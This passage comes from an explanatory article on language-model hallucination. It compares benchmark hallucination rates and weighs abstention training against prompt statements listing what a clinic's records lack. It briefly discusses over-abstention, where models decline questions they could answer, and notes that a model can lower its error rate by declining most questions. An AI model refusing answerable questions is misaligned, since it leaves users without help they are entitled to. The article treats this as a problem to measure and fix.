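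The rate can be misleading without the other columns. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers overall, because it knows more. If Fable declined one fewer question per hundred and answered that one correctly, its wrong answers would stay at 12% but its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. A model can also get a low rate by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

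Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on *c*, which is again how many times more harmful a wrong answer is than an abstention. If partly right answers count as abstentions, the harm per hundred questions is 12*c* + 9 for Fable and 5*c* + 37 for Carbon, so Carbon is better when *c* is above 4.

General ability doesn't predict the hallucination rate either. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than newer and generally more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but their hallucination rates were 11% and 50%. Differences in post-training are the most likely reason, although the test can't confirm this.

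The rate can also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and the rate on the previous version of the test fell from 60% to 54% while accuracy rose by 8 points. A clinic that relies on a model's own caution should therefore retest the model after each update.

These results concern only what models remember. Every question has an answer that a model could have learned, and the model receives no documents. A low rate is a good sign for a clinic's assistant, but it doesn't show how the model would behave when given records that cover everything about the clinic except parking.

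### Training compared with a statement in the prompt

The table compares abstention training with negative-knowledge statements.

| | Abstention training | Negative-knowledge statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gaps does it cover? | The model's own, and flaws in the question | Those of the records |
| Does it cover facts about this clinic? | Only through a general habit of checking | Yes |
| What does a change cost? | Another training run | Editing a line |
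| Does it work on new subjects? | Sometimes | A scope boundary does; a listed gap doesn't |
| What determines over-abstention? | The reward and the mix of training questions | The wording and the model |

Training has the greatest advantage over prompt statements when nobody has listed the gap. The clinic's developer can't foresee a question about a rare drug interaction, but a well-trained model may still abstain if it lacks the answer. TruthRL reduced wrong answers on all three question sets not used in its training, so the effect isn't limited to the training questions.

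But a model trained before the clinic opened can't have learned that this clinic never published a parking price. At best, it learned a general rule, such as that it tends to be wrong about the prices of small local businesses. That rule would lead the model to decline instead of making up a price, but the model would still need the statement in the prompt to tell the patient that the clinic has no price on record or that reception can help.

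In principle, the clinic could fine-tune a model to reply "not recorded" to questions about parking. The model's weights would then hold a second copy of the list of gaps, which would be much harder to update. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips for each 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, or nearly 19 hours on a machine with eight of them. Fine-tuning on a few replies would take far less time, but the clinic would have to repeat it when it set a price, and check each time that the model hadn't started declining other questions, whereas it could update a list in the prompt by deleting one line.

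Over-abstention is also easier to correct when it comes from the prompt than when it comes from training. The prompt's author can remove a sentence, ask the same questions again and compare the answers. A clinic that uses a model through an online service can't reverse over-abstention that was trained into the model, though it can choose another model.

Neither method suits every case of pretended ignorance. The model knows that paracetamol is acetaminophen, so TruthRL's reward would encourage it to say so. If the clinic wants answers only from its records, it has to state that in the prompt, and even a model that knows its own limits very well may not follow the instruction.

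### Training a model to use the list

Training and prompting can also work together, because a developer can train a model to respond to what its prompt says. Shi and colleagues trained models with prompts that permitted them to abstain, and the models learned when to do so. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* rewards a model according to a threshold stated in the question. The same approach could make models better at using lists of gaps.

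The training examples would need to vary the list and the records separately. The table shows one possible set for the question "What does parking cost?"

| List of gaps | Records | Reply to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Includes parking prices | No price | "The records don't give a price" |
| Includes other topics only | No price | "The records don't give a price" |
| Includes other topics only | $4 an hour | "$4 an hour" |
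| Includes parking prices, dated 1 December | $4 an hour, dated 10 December | "$4 an hour" |

If trained on only the first and third rows, a model could learn to check the list and ignore the records, and might then invent a price whenever a topic wasn't on the list. The second row prevents this. The fourth teaches the model to prefer a newer record to an outdated entry, so that following the list more closely doesn't make it withhold correct answers more often. The examples should also cover many organisations and kinds of record, since the relabelling experiment shows how badly training on a narrow set can carry over to other cases.
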